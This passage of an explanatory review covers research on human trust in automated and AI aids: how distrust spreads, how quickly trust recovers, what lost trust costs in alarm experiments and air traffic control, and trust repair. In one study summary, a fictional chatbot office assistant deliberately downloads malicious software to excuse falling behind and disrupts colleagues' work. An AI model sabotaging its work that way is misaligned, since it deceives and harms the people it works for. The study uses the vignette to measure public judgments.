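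Longoni and colleagues also asked some participants whether they would apply for a service that used an algorithm. Those who had read about an algorithm's failure were less willing to apply than those who had read about a person's failure, with effect sizes from 0.27 to 0.55. Participants were only saying what they would do in an imagined situation.

### Blaming the wrong adviser

When an operator uses two AI aids and something goes wrong, she may blame the one that did less harm. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval battle game in which players made real choices and earned more for better scores. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, another recommended how many should attack the enemy's, and the player made the final decision. Each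 game lasted up to seven minutes, and players saw the final score only at the end. The analysis covers 26 people, who played six games each.

Neither adviser was ideal. The defence adviser favoured sending several aircraft at once, as soon as the enemy arrived, although players scored better when they sent them later and more gradually. The timing of attacks mattered less. But after a bad game, many players left their defence unchanged and delayed their attacks, against the attack adviser's recommendation. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players had misplaced the blame.

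The delay and the pair of advisers make this experiment more like a control room than most of those above. If a plant fault takes hours to resolve and two aids gave advice along the way, the operator may have trouble working out which one misled her. But Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from changes in strategy and did not analyse the trust ratings they collected for both advisers. A player who delayed attacks may simply have been keeping aircraft in reserve. Every player also had both the delay and the second adviser, so the experiment can't show which caused the misplaced corrections.

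### From one AI to AI in general

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested the widest kind of spread in two online experiments. In the first, 720 people read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse to fall behind with its work, which also disrupted its colleagues' work; in the other, it followed standard procedure. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely assistants of that kind were to act immorally.

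The story of sabotage raised the rating for chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93, and for human assistants in general from 2.67 to 3.49 (overall effect, partial eta squared = 0.13). The increase was not significantly larger for chatbots, so this experiment gives little evidence that people generalise more readily about AI than about other people.

The second experiment did find a difference. It named the assistant Ezal and asked 684 people about all AIs and all humans instead of assistants. The sabotage raised the rating for AIs in general from 2.51 to 3.61 when Ezal was an AI, while the rating for humans in general rose only from 4.05 to 4.15 when Ezal was human. The difference between these two changes was fairly small (partial eta squared = 0.04).

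Manoli and colleagues changed several things between the experiments, including the name and the size of the group, so it isn't clear which change mattered. "Humans in general" is also an odd comparison, because participants had met far more people than AIs, and one bad example could reasonably change their view of AI more.

The valve case differs from both experiments in two ways. Participants judged whether AIs behave morally, but an operator can think an aid harmless and still doubt its diagnoses. The fictional assistant also did damage on purpose, while the aid in the valve case had swapped sensor labels. An accidental error may affect judgments of other AIs much less than sabotage does, and neither experiment included one.

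## How far trust falls and how long it takes to return

Most experiments on the spread of distrust measured it once, soon after a failure, so they can't show how long it lasts. A few experiments repeatedly asked the same people about their trust while the system failed and then worked again. Trust dropped at once and came back over several trials or a few minutes.

### Trial by trial in a simulated plant

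John Lee and Neville Moray tracked trust in a simulated pasteurisation plant. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) lists the plant's subsystems as two pumps and a heater. Participants did 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

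*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with the plant. In the first, the effects of a fault spread over several trials, whether the fault was brief or continuous. Trust could begin to recover while a fault continued, but it did not return to its previous level. Participants may have learned how the faulty pump behaved and worked around it.

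Lee and Moray described these changes with a time-series model, which predicts each value in a sequence partly from the values before it. In simplified form, it is:

T(t) = φ × T(t − 1) + a × P(t) − b × F(t) + e(t)

T(t) is trust after trial t, P(t) is the plant's output and F(t) is the size of any fault. The last term, e(t), is the part of trust that the other terms don't account for. The constants φ, a and b come from fitting the model to the ratings. The full version also includes the output and fault from the previous trial.

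The constant φ determines how much of the previous trial's trust carries over, so a person who distrusted the pump after one trial will still partly distrust it after the next, even if it worked. Gao and Lee (2006) call this inertia in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*. They use a carry-over of 0.5, which had fitted an earlier study of a similar task. At that value, half of the loss in trust remains after one good trial, a quarter after two and about 3% after five, provided the person recognises at once that the pump is working again.

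An operator may not immediately recognise a change in the automation's capability, so Gao and Lee model her belief about that capability separately from the capability itself. They used data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice plant in four-minute trials. Some heard a continuous sound that changed with the state of the plant, and others heard unrelated noise. The model fitted well when belief moved half of the way towards the automation's true capability at each step with the informative sound, but only a tenth of the way with the noise. At those rates, closing 90% of the gap takes 4 steps with the sound and 22 with the noise. Gao and Lee chose these values to fit the data, so the exact numbers are weak evidence. But trust showed less inertia among the people who heard the informative sound, which suggests that a display showing how well the automation is working could shorten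 the time trust takes to adjust.

The model also predicts that if an operator can judge the automation only while using it, her belief drifts back towards her first impression while she works by hand, and she slowly forgets the fault. In the loop that Lee and See described, her last bad experience keeps her trust low. Gao and Lee's data cannot show which account is right for automation, because every trial began under automatic control and participants always had a chance to see how it was performing.

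In a related pasteurisation study, Muir and Moray (1996) concluded that people's trust rests at first on faith that the machine will cope in future, then on its dependability, and finally on its predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability predicted trust best throughout. (John Lee was not involved.) FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the outcome as "failed" in its entry for the original study, *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*. That verdict applies to the order in which different beliefs shape trust, not to how far trust falls after a fault or how long it takes to return. However, the newer participants used automatic control more than the original ones had, so results from the early 1990s may not describe how people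 use automation today.

### When trust returns but use does not

In Lee's second experiment, participants' use of automatic control depended on both their trust in it and their confidence in running the plant by hand. The model for use is:

U(t) = c × U(t − 1) + d × [T(t) − S(t)] + B + e(t)

U(t) is how much the person used automatic control on trial t, and S(t) is her confidence in her manual control. B is her bias towards or against automation, and c and d are fitted constants. The model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much participants relied on automatic control. It also worked in a third experiment with different faults, where people's biases matched their general attitudes to automation.

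Trust accounts for only part of those percentages. People tend to repeat what they did on the last trial, and some prefer automation throughout. A model that includes both tendencies could fit fairly well even if trust added little.

The link between trust and use may be stronger for machines than for people. *The dynamics of trust* reports two simulated process-control experiments that compared automation with human partners. Trust was related to how participants allocated tasks in both cases, but less strongly with human partners.

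Gao and Lee noticed that their participants usually spent a whole trial on either automatic or manual control, so they added a threshold to their model. In the model, a person switches to automatic control when her trust exceeds her self-confidence by 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1, and switches to manual control when her trust falls below her self-confidence by the same amount. Between those points, she stays with whichever she is already using.

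Suppose an operator's self-confidence stays at 0.6, and she starts on automatic control with her trust at 0.8. A fault cuts her trust to 0.3, so she switches to manual. Her trust later returns to 0.8, but that is only 0.2 above her self-confidence, too small a gap to make her switch back unless a random fluctuation raises her trust further. Her trust ratings therefore show a complete recovery that doesn't appear in the control log. If the fault had cut her trust only to 0.4, she would have stayed on automatic, and the log would not have shown her loss of trust.

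### Minute by minute in a driving simulator

Ebinger and colleagues followed trust over much shorter intervals in the experiment that tested the mental-model account. Their 40 drivers were aged 19 to 52 and had little or no experience of automated driving. Each completed three drives of about 15 minutes along the same 33 km of simulated motorway. Drivers could watch YouTube on a tablet but remained responsible for safety. Eight times per drive, the researchers asked them over an intercom to rate their current trust in the system from 1 to 7. The questions came 10 and 90 seconds after events on the road. Eye-tracking glasses recorded whether drivers were looking at the road or the tablet.

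In the first drive, the weather was sunny and the system was highly reliable. In the second, it rained heavily, the car sometimes drifted slightly towards the lane marking, and drivers believed that half of their pay depended on their performance. Average trust was about a third lower in the second drive (3.77) than in the first (5.72), although the car never left its lane in either. The drifting may have lowered trust by giving drivers some reason to doubt the car, but the riskier conditions may have lowered it too. Similarly, a low rating during a plant emergency could reflect the danger as much as the aid's record.

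The two swerves into the next lane came in the third drive, early for half of the drivers and late for the rest. The analysis of recovery covers the 20 drivers with early failures, whose trust fell by an average of 31% from the rating before the failure to the one after it. Ten seconds after the second swerve ended, their trust was significantly higher than at the previous rating. It kept rising over the next two ratings and eventually returned to its starting level. Assuming a steady speed, about 11 minutes of the drive remained after the second swerve, so recovery took no longer than that.

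Drivers went back to their videos as soon as the swerving ended, while their trust was still recovering. But Ebinger and colleagues measured monitoring in one-minute blocks and trust at separate moments, and they say they cannot tell from their data whether behaviour recovers differently from trust.

Trust may not have recovered as fully as it appeared to. With only 20 drivers, the study could have missed a small lasting loss. Trust also tends to build up during a drive, so drivers who returned to their starting level may still have trusted the car less than they would have without the swerves.

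A full recovery also does not mean that the drivers' trust was calibrated. The car had left its lane twice in 15 minutes, and the researchers had told drivers nothing about its limitations. A driver who trusted it as much as before was ignoring good evidence that it could swerve again. But in the valve case, the engineers had found and fixed the cause, so the operator had a better reason to return to her earlier level of trust.

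In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026), drivers had less chance to regain trust because the automated car never completed a drive without a failure. The analysis covers 50 people aged 19 to 39, who each took four simulated drives of about five minutes. In every drive, the car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely, and it displayed a warning in only two of the four. Trust was significantly lower after the session than before it. Whether the car gave a warning was the main influence on the ratings drivers gave after each drive.

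### What makes the fall larger

The same error can reduce trust more in some circumstances than in others. Yang and colleagues studied this with 75 people whose average age was 23. Participants looked at 150 pictures and then completed 40 trials. In each trial, they saw two pictures and chose the one they thought they had seen before. An automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time then recommended an answer, and they made a final choice. After learning whether that choice was correct, they rated their trust in the aid.

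Trust fell more after a wrong recommendation than it rose after a correct one. The fall was larger when participants' final choice was also wrong. It was slightly larger when they had got the answer right on their own, although the evidence for this was weaker. A correct recommendation raised trust more when participants' first choice had been wrong.

In a control room, these effects could work against each other. An operator who catches a wrong diagnosis avoids the bad outcome, so she should lose less trust. But she also learns that she can manage without the aid, which may make her lose more. If the aid wrongly identifies valve A as the fault, two operators could therefore lose different amounts of trust, depending on whether they already suspected valve B and whether the error delayed the response.

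The severity of the error matters too. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. They asked 364 people online to imagine using an AI to check images, either for military security or to protect children on social media. The AI classified 14 images. For most participants, it made one false alarm, flagging a harmless image as dangerous, either first, last or at a random point. For the rest, it made no errors. A separate group of 117 people had judged whether each false alarm was severe or mild.

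Participants rated their trust once, at the end, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.03 in the severe-error conditions and 3.27 in the mild-error ones. Trust was lowest, averaging 2.72, among people who saw a severe error on the last image. It averaged 3.35 among those who saw a mild error on the last image, so a late error did not always lower trust much. In the military version, trust was 0.85 points lower after a severe final error than after no error. The social media version showed no significant differences of this kind.

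### Whether early or late errors do more damage

Freel and colleagues conclude that severe errors do the most harm late in an interaction. They suggest that people give extra weight to recent events and that a late error leaves less time for trust to recover. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations, because nobody rated their trust again after seeing more correct answers.

The study by Freel and colleagues also gives limited support for the claim that late errors are worse than early ones. Average trust was 3.01 when the error came last and 3.11 when it came first. For the military version, they list significant differences between a severe final error and either a mild error or no error, but they do not list the direct comparison between a severe final error and a severe first one. Such comparisons are weak because the 364 participants were spread over 16 versions of the experiment,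 leaving only about 23 in each.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether early or late failures damage trust more, and Ebinger and colleagues attribute the disagreement to when and how the researchers measured trust. In one study, participants filled in a questionnaire after they finished using the automation, and late failures appeared worse. In another, researchers added up ratings from throughout the interaction, and early failures appeared worse.

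Both results can come from the same pattern of trust. Suppose a person rates her trust ten times on a seven-point scale and normally gives a 7. An error lowers her rating to 4, and each later rating is one point higher until she is back at 7. The error comes just before the second rating in one version of the session and just before the tenth in the other.

| Measure | Early error | Late error | Apparent result |
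|---|---|---|---|
| Final rating | 7 | 4 | Late errors are worse |
| Average of all ten ratings | 6.4 | 6.7 | Early errors are worse |
| Drop from the rating before the error to the one after | 3 | 3 | Timing makes no difference |

The person reacts identically to the early and late errors. Her final rating makes the late error look worse because the session ends before her trust can recover. Her average rating makes the early error look worse because it includes all her low ratings after that error, but the session has time for only one after the late error.

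Ebinger and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing ratings just before and just after the failure. They expressed the drop as a percentage because trust builds during a drive, leaving more to lose later. The average drop was 31% after early failures and 35% after late ones, which was not a significant difference. But drivers varied widely, and a rough 95% confidence interval from the study's figures runs from a drop 12 percentage points larger after early failures to one 19 points larger after late failures, so timing could still matter.

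The operator in the valve case is like a participant who sees the error on the last image. If the aid had nothing to diagnose for a month, its mistake about valve A remained the latest diagnosis she had seen. If surveyed during that month, she would report low trust, even if a few correct diagnoses would have restored it.

### Recovery times compared

The results are hard to compare because the researchers used different scales and stopped measuring at different points. In three of the five rows below, the recovery time is unknown because of the study's design or analysis.

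| Study | People and system | Size of the fall | Time or trials to recovery | Complete recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Moray | Simulated pasteurisation plant | Sharp fall after each fault | Several trials | Not while a fault continued |
| Ebinger and colleagues, early failures | 20 drivers in a simulator | 31% | Up to about 11 minutes after the second failure | Yes, to the starting level |
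| Ebinger and colleagues, late failures | 20 drivers in a simulator | 35% | Unknown; about 3 minutes of driving remained | Unknown |
| Correa-Jullian and colleagues | 50 drivers in a simulator | Significant fall over the session | Unknown; every drive included a failure | Unknown |
| Freel and colleagues, severe final error in the military version | Online participants using an AI image classifier | 0.85 points on a five-point scale, compared with no error | Unknown; one rating at the end | Unknown |

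### Why simulator minutes do not convert into shifts

A driver whose car has stopped swerving sees it hold its lane continuously, so 90 seconds provide a lot of evidence that it is working again. A diagnostic aid in a control room may go weeks without a real fault to diagnose, and the operator may never learn whether its answer was right. Several months of shifts could therefore give an operator less evidence than eleven minutes of steady driving give a driver.

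Five trials in Gao and Lee's experiment took 20 minutes, but an operator who sees one confirmed diagnosis a month would need five months to see five. Counting trials instead of minutes adjusts for this difference in pace, but not for the difference in evidence. Participants saw four minutes of continuous control in each trial, while a correct diagnosis shows only that the aid was right about one fault. There is no reason to expect a trial and a diagnosis to restore the same amount of trust.

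The experiments also made people keep using the system, or at least keep watching it, because trials ran on a schedule and the orange juice plant returned to automatic control at the start of each one. In a real control room, an operator with working drawings and her own experience can ignore an aid for as long as the plant's rules allow. She may also spend days off shift, hear colleagues talk about valve A, or read an engineer's account of the repair, any of which could speed up or slow down the return of her trust.

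The stakes and the people also differ. A swerve in a simulator cannot injure anyone, and Lee and Moray's participants had ten training trials before the experiment, while an operator may have years of experience. Her greater confidence in her own skill could keep her on manual control for longer, as in the threshold example, but her knowledge of the plant could also help her recognise sooner that the aid is working again.

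Freel and colleagues' experiment took participants about 14 minutes, and Lee and Moray's took three days, so neither can show whether a month of distrust, as in the valve case, is unusually long. To measure how long trust takes to return in a real control room, researchers would need to record how many shifts each operator worked and how many diagnoses she saw and later learned were correct.

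## What lost trust costs in performance, in experiments and in working systems

In the valve case, the operator lost twenty minutes by ignoring a correct answer. Distrust can also take up time and attention less visibly. An operator may accept the aid's answers but check each one twice, which delays her response to a real fault. She may stop believing the aid when it reports nothing wrong and watch the tank level herself, leaving less attention for the rest of the plant. If she switches the aid off, she loses its help with every later fault.

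Whether any of this makes her performance worse depends on how good the aid is and how well she does without it.

### What ignoring an aid costs over 200 decisions

Suppose an operator has to make 200 decisions. The aid is right 95% of the time, and she is right 80% of the time on her own. She makes 190 correct decisions if she always follows the aid and 160 if she always ignores it, so ignoring it leads to 30 more errors. If a fault cuts the aid's accuracy to 70%, always following it would give her only 140 correct decisions, so ignoring it would prevent 20 errors.

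The operator does equally well following or ignoring the aid when its accuracy matches her own, so a more skilled operator loses less by distrusting it. If she were right 92% of the time on her own, she would make six more wrong decisions by ignoring the working aid, instead of 30 more.

Distrust that helps during a fault lowers performance if it outlasts the fault. Suppose the fault affects the first 40 of the 200 decisions, and engineers then restore the aid to 95%. By ignoring the aid during the fault, the operator gains four correct decisions on average. After the repair, she loses an average of 0.15 of a decision each time she ignores it, so her gain is gone after 27 decisions. If she ignores it to the end, she averages 160 correct decisions, compared with 180 for a colleague who follows the aid throughout, including during the fault.

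She could do better still by comparing the aid's answer with her own. If their errors are independent, at least one answer is right 99% of the time with the working aid and 94% of the time with the faulty one. If she could always tell which answer was right, she would make 198 correct decisions with the working aid and 188 with the faulty one. Nobody can always tell, and comparing answers takes time, but a faulty aid can still help someone who checks its answers.

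### False alarms and misses in a controlled experiment

False alarms and misses affect people differently, although the 200-decision example treats all errors alike. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley compared the two kinds of error in an experiment with 32 undergraduates (*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, 2006). Participants followed a drifting target with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. On half of the 30-second trials, the needle left its safe range, and participants had to press a key as quickly as possible.

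One group had no aid. The others had an aid that sounded an alarm when it detected a failure and was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Over the 80 trials that counted, the false-alarm-prone aid caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms. The miss-prone aid caught eight failures and gave no false alarms, so both were right on 60% of trials. Participants knew which kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether they had answered correctly.

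In the table, d′ measures how well people told real failures from normal readings. Higher values mean better detection, and zero means they were guessing.

| Aid | Detection (d′) | Response time, all trials | Response time after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s | 0.91 s (matching trials, without an alarm) |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
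| Prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

People whose aid gave false alarms detected failures less well than people with no aid. They also took almost twice as long to respond to a true alarm as unaided people took to spot the failure themselves. People with an aid that missed some failures responded to its alarms as fast as people with a perfect aid. Its alarms were always right, so people had no reason to doubt them.

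Dixon and colleagues also recorded how often participants agreed with the aid. Those rates imply that participants answered about 95% of trials correctly with the perfect aid, 89% with the miss-prone one and 82% with the false-alarm-prone one. Participants with the miss-prone aid caught 95% of the failures it missed, while those with the false-alarm-prone aid rejected only 65% of its false alarms. Both groups did much better than the 60% they would have scored by following their aid every time. The false-alarm group could have done better by ignoring the aid, although a sudden alarm is difficult to ignore.

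Participants also did worse on the joystick task when the aid was imperfect. Their average tracking error was 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone one, compared with 98 to 131 in the other two groups. The difference between the two imperfect aids could be due to chance, since each group had only about eight people.

### How much of that cost comes from distrust

Some of the extra checking in this experiment was sensible. Only 40 of the false-alarm-prone aid's 72 alarms were correct, so participants had good reason to look at the gauge before responding. Slow responses to true alarms were therefore partly due to the aid's unreliability, and even perfectly calibrated trust would not have removed that part of the delay.

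But that aid was always right when it was silent, so participants could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded and given the joystick their full attention. Instead, their tracking was worse even on trials with no alarm and no failure. The false alarms had apparently made them doubt the aid's silence as well as its alarms.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people conclude the aid is prone to error. They also suggest that the interruptions themselves may have disrupted people's tracking, whether or not they distrusted the aid. People with the false-alarm-prone aid heard 72 alarms, compared with 40 for the perfect aid and eight for the miss-prone one. The researchers measured tracking only before any failure or alarm in each trial, so the disruption would have had to carry over from earlier trials. They collected no trust ratings that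 could help decide between the explanations.

Eye movements give some support to the idea that false alarms make people check more. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where people looked while flying a simulated drone with an aid that monitored its systems. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew participants' attention towards the gauges and away from their other tasks, but the study was too small to support strong claims.

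These experiments exaggerate some features of control-room work and leave out others. Failures were far more common in the gauge experiment than they are in a control room, and one extra second matters little when a diagnosis takes ten minutes. The finding about checking while the aid is silent is more relevant, because a plant is normal most of the time. An operator who no longer trusts an aid to alert her to problems could spend much of every shift on checks she doesn't need.

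People may also put less effort into helping a system after it fails. Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, had 54 people play a game in which they and a robot moved boxes out of a house. Some boxes could only be moved by both together, and the robot failed during the second game for half of the players. The failure lowered players' trust in the robot and made them less dependable partners to it. In a control room, an operator might stop telling the aid what an inspection had found, which could make its later diagnoses worse.

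### Looking for the cry-wolf effect in air traffic control

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to ignore true alarms, or respond to them slowly, after too many false ones. The slow responses to true alarms in the gauge experiment are an example. If the effect were as strong in working systems, it should be easy to find among air traffic controllers, whose computers constantly warn them that two aircraft may come too close or that one is flying too low.

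Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, examined 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude alerts from 22 US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) facilities. These included en-route facilities, which handle aircraft between airports, and terminal facilities, which handle aircraft near them. The researchers matched computer records with voice recordings to see what controllers did about each alert.

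| Type of alert | En route, no response | Terminal, no response |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict between two aircraft | 62% | 44% |
| Aircraft too low | 91% | 61% |

None of the unanswered alerts came with an operational error, such as a loss of the required distance between aircraft, so these figures may not show widespread disuse. When controllers acted on a conflict, they did so before the alert 67% of the time. About a third of the conflict alerts were so brief that either the controller had already solved the problem or it had resolved itself. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were a nuisance, meaning the system had followed its rules correctly but gave the controller no useful information. They warn that so many nuisance alerts could make controllers respond poorly to a real one, but their figures do not show that this had happened.

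Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, tested directly whether controllers who get more false alerts learn to ignore alerts. They used radar tracks from five facilities to classify 497 conflict alerts as true or false and to see whether and when an aircraft changed course. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not miss more true ones, respond later or lose separation between aircraft more often. Here too, controllers often acted before the alert.

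This is good evidence that a high rate of false alerts does not always make professionals ignore true ones. It is weaker evidence that there is no effect, because a comparison of five facilities could miss a modest one. Facilities also vary in traffic and staffing, which could hide an effect.

Controllers may also be able to check an alert more easily than an operator can, because they watch the aircraft on radar all the time and an alert usually concerns something they can already see. The students in the gauge experiment had to do mental arithmetic to check an alarm, and an operator may have to send someone to a valve. False alarms may therefore do more harm where checking is hard, although neither air traffic study tested this.

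Some alert systems are far less reliable than those in the American studies. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examines a system for high-altitude traffic in West Africa that issued 315 conflict alerts in 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false, so a controller who ignored every alert would have been right more than 99% of the time but would have missed the two real conflicts.

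### The altitude warning at Guam

Nuisance alerts can also lead an organisation to remove a warning for everyone. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit high ground about three miles from Guam's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The airport's radar system had a minimum safe altitude warning, which alerts controllers to low aircraft so that they can tell the pilots. It gave no alert for flight 801 because staff had restricted it to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out to reduce nuisance alerts.

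The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) states that the restriction was meant to eliminate numerous nuisance alerts. Staff at Guam prepared the change in March 1993, and it took effect in February 1995. Local, regional and technical staff had reportedly agreed to it until somebody found a better solution, but they left no record of the agreement. An inspection in July 1995 noted that the warning was inhibited, and a software update in April 1996 left it inhibited.

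The restriction had lasted two and a half years by the time of the crash. Seventeen days later, the FAA restored the full warning with new settings that reduced false alerts. The system still produced about 18 nuisance alarms a day, so the staff's original complaint was valid. But their solution had removed almost all of the warning's protection, and apparently nobody had set a date for trying the full warning again. While the restriction was in place, controllers at Guam had almost no alerts from which to judge the system.

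The missing warning was only one of several causes. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000) mainly blames the captain for not properly briefing or flying the approach, and the two other crew members for not monitoring him effectively. It lists his fatigue and the airline's training as contributing to those failures. The FAA contributed to the accident by restricting the warning and managing the system poorly. The approach controller had also stopped monitoring the flight after passing it to the tower, and he did not notice a different low-altitude warning that appeared on his en-route display about six seconds before impact.

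None of these records contains a measure of how much anyone at Guam trusted the system. Official accounts come close to blaming the restriction on distrust, and the FAA's web page on the accident, *Boeing 747-300*, attributes it to "reliability concerns". But staff could have found the false warnings intolerable while still believing that a real one would be accurate.

Guam was not the only case. IFATCA (2024), the international federation of controllers' associations, reports that nuisance alerts have led some air traffic organisations to deactivate safety systems completely. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend a safer way to silence an alert, similar to a snooze button, in which the alert returns automatically when the situation meets further criteria. A control room that suspends an AI aid after an error could likewise decide in advance when engineers will test it again.

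### Pilots and automatic ground-collision avoidance

Distrust may do more harm when a system can act by itself. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on American F-16 fighters takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It rolls the wings level, pulls up sharply and hands control back to the pilot. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, report that it has been credited with saving 13 pilots since entering service in 2014. Pilots can switch it off, and if they had done so because of false alarms, some of those 13 would probably have died.

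The engineers of the Air Force's collision avoidance system therefore put not interfering with a pilot's mission ahead of preventing collisions. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how they worked out when the system should act. Test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their own comfort. They also rated their anxiety, so that the engineers could tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. The engineers then set the system to act after the point where a pilot would stop seeing a pull-up as a nuisance, but before the last point where the aircraft could still clear the ground. The time between these two points is called the nuisance budget.

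Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots with experience of the system and found that they trusted it mainly because it was good at avoiding false alarms. It also helped that the system was reliable in tests, that its manoeuvre was familiar, and that two arrows on the pilot's display showed when it was about to act. But the pilots' trust seems to have been fragile. Hobbs and Li cite a study in which one pilot predicted that a single mistake would probably make pilots switch the system off.

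That is one pilot's prediction, and the interviews did not track what pilots did after an error. Test pilots also see how a system is developed, which may make them unusually forgiving or strict. But pilots have a plausible reason to react more strongly than controllers did. A controller can ignore a false alert, while a false activation of Auto-GCAS takes control of the aircraft from the pilot. By the same reasoning, an AI aid that operates valves by itself may lose its users after fewer errors than one that only gives advice.

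The solution may be hard to copy in current AI aids. Auto-GCAS contains no machine learning, and its engineers could reduce false alarms largely by adjusting when it acts. A language model has no comparable setting that engineers could adjust to make it misdiagnose valves less often.

### Distrust, overload and poor design

An operator who trusts an alarm may still not have time to respond to it. In July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody could have looked into each alarm at that rate, even if they trusted them all, so the two operators' failure to find the important ones is poor evidence of distrust.

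Bad design can also look like distrust. A controller may fail to respond to an alert because she never heard it, and better speakers would help her in a way that raising her trust would not. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend placing the speakers next to controllers' displays, limiting how far controllers can turn the volume down, and making the text of alerts easier to read.

A log that records only the alarm and the lack of a response cannot separate these explanations. Other evidence could help:

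| Possible reason for no response | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Distrust | Responses to true alarms become slower or rarer after false ones, at the same workload |
| Overload | Responses become rarer when many alarms arrive together, including alarms that operators consider reliable |
| Poor design | Operators did not see or hear the alarm, and respond more often after a change to the display or sound |
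| Earlier action | The log shows that the operator had already dealt with the problem |

More than one reason can apply at once, and distrust may result from the others. An operator who gets hundreds of useless alarms in a shift is overloaded and has good reason to doubt the next one. Cutting the number of alarms might improve her performance by reducing both her workload and her distrust, so the improvement would not show how much distrust alone had harmed it.

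### Why incident records cannot isolate trust

FAA managers asked for the study of controllers' alerts after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly. In the study, controllers gave no response to 62% of ordinary en-route conflict alerts, and none of these involved an operational error. Reading only the incident reports could therefore give the misleading impression that ignoring alerts was unusual and dangerous. Because non-response is so common, a missing response before an accident is weak evidence that distrust caused the accident.

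Incident records also leave out the occasions when distrust helped. Investigators may report on an operator who rejects a correct diagnosis, but they have no incident to investigate when an operator rejects a wrong one and finds the right valve. In the 200-decision example, these records would include the correct answers the operator rejected and omit the wrong ones she caught, so distrust would look harmful even while the aid was faulty.

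Investigators usually have no measure of trust from before the event. They can interview the people involved, but people who have just been through an accident may remember doubts they did not have at the time, or may prefer to blame the equipment. Several things also usually go wrong together, as they did at Guam. The NTSB had detailed radar data and recordings of that crash, but said it could not determine whether it would still have happened if the approach controller had followed his procedures. Determining how much a person's trust contributed would be even harder.

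A better estimate would come from comparing the same operators' responses to true alarms before and after a false one, at a similar workload, with trust ratings collected at the time. Wickens and colleagues came closer than any accident report, because their air traffic data included uneventful alerts as well as losses of separation. But they compared facilities instead of following individual controllers over time, and radar tracks do not record what a controller thought of the alert.

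## Whether feedback, explanations and apologies restore appropriate trust

Once the engineers had corrected the sensor labels in the valve case, they could have told the operator what had gone wrong, shown her the aid's record since the fix, or programmed the aid to apologise. Researchers call such actions trust repair, and they usually count a repair as a success if trust ratings rise afterwards. But higher ratings help only if operators make better decisions. A stricter test is whether operators then accept more of the aid's correct outputs without accepting more of its wrong ones.

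### How trust can rise while the test fails

Suppose an aid gives 100 diagnoses, 80 of them correct. An operator who has recently seen it fail accepts 48 of the correct ones and four of the wrong ones. The table compares this with what she might do with the same diagnoses after a message reassuring her that the aid is good, or after one telling her which sensors were at fault.

| | Trust rating (1 to 5) | Correct diagnoses accepted (of 80) | Wrong diagnoses accepted (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) |
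|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any message | 2.5 | 48 | 4 | 64 |
| After the reassurance | 3.5 | 60 | 15 | 65 |
| After the specific explanation | 3.5 | 72 | 3 | 89 |

The reassurance and the explanation both raise the operator's trust by one point and her overall acceptance of the AI's diagnoses from 52% to 75%. But after the reassurance, she no longer distinguishes correct diagnoses from wrong ones and accepts 75% of each. If accepting a wrong diagnosis does nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the reassurance more than doubles the harm from her mistakes, while the explanation roughly halves it.

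It is hard to test whether a repair, such as an apology, restores appropriate trust, because the test needs many wrong outputs. An aid that is right 95% of the time gives only about five wrong answers in 100, too few to show whether the repair changed how often people accept them. Many repair experiments contain one error and then ask for ratings, so they cannot show whether the repair restored appropriate trust.

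### Showing people the aid's record

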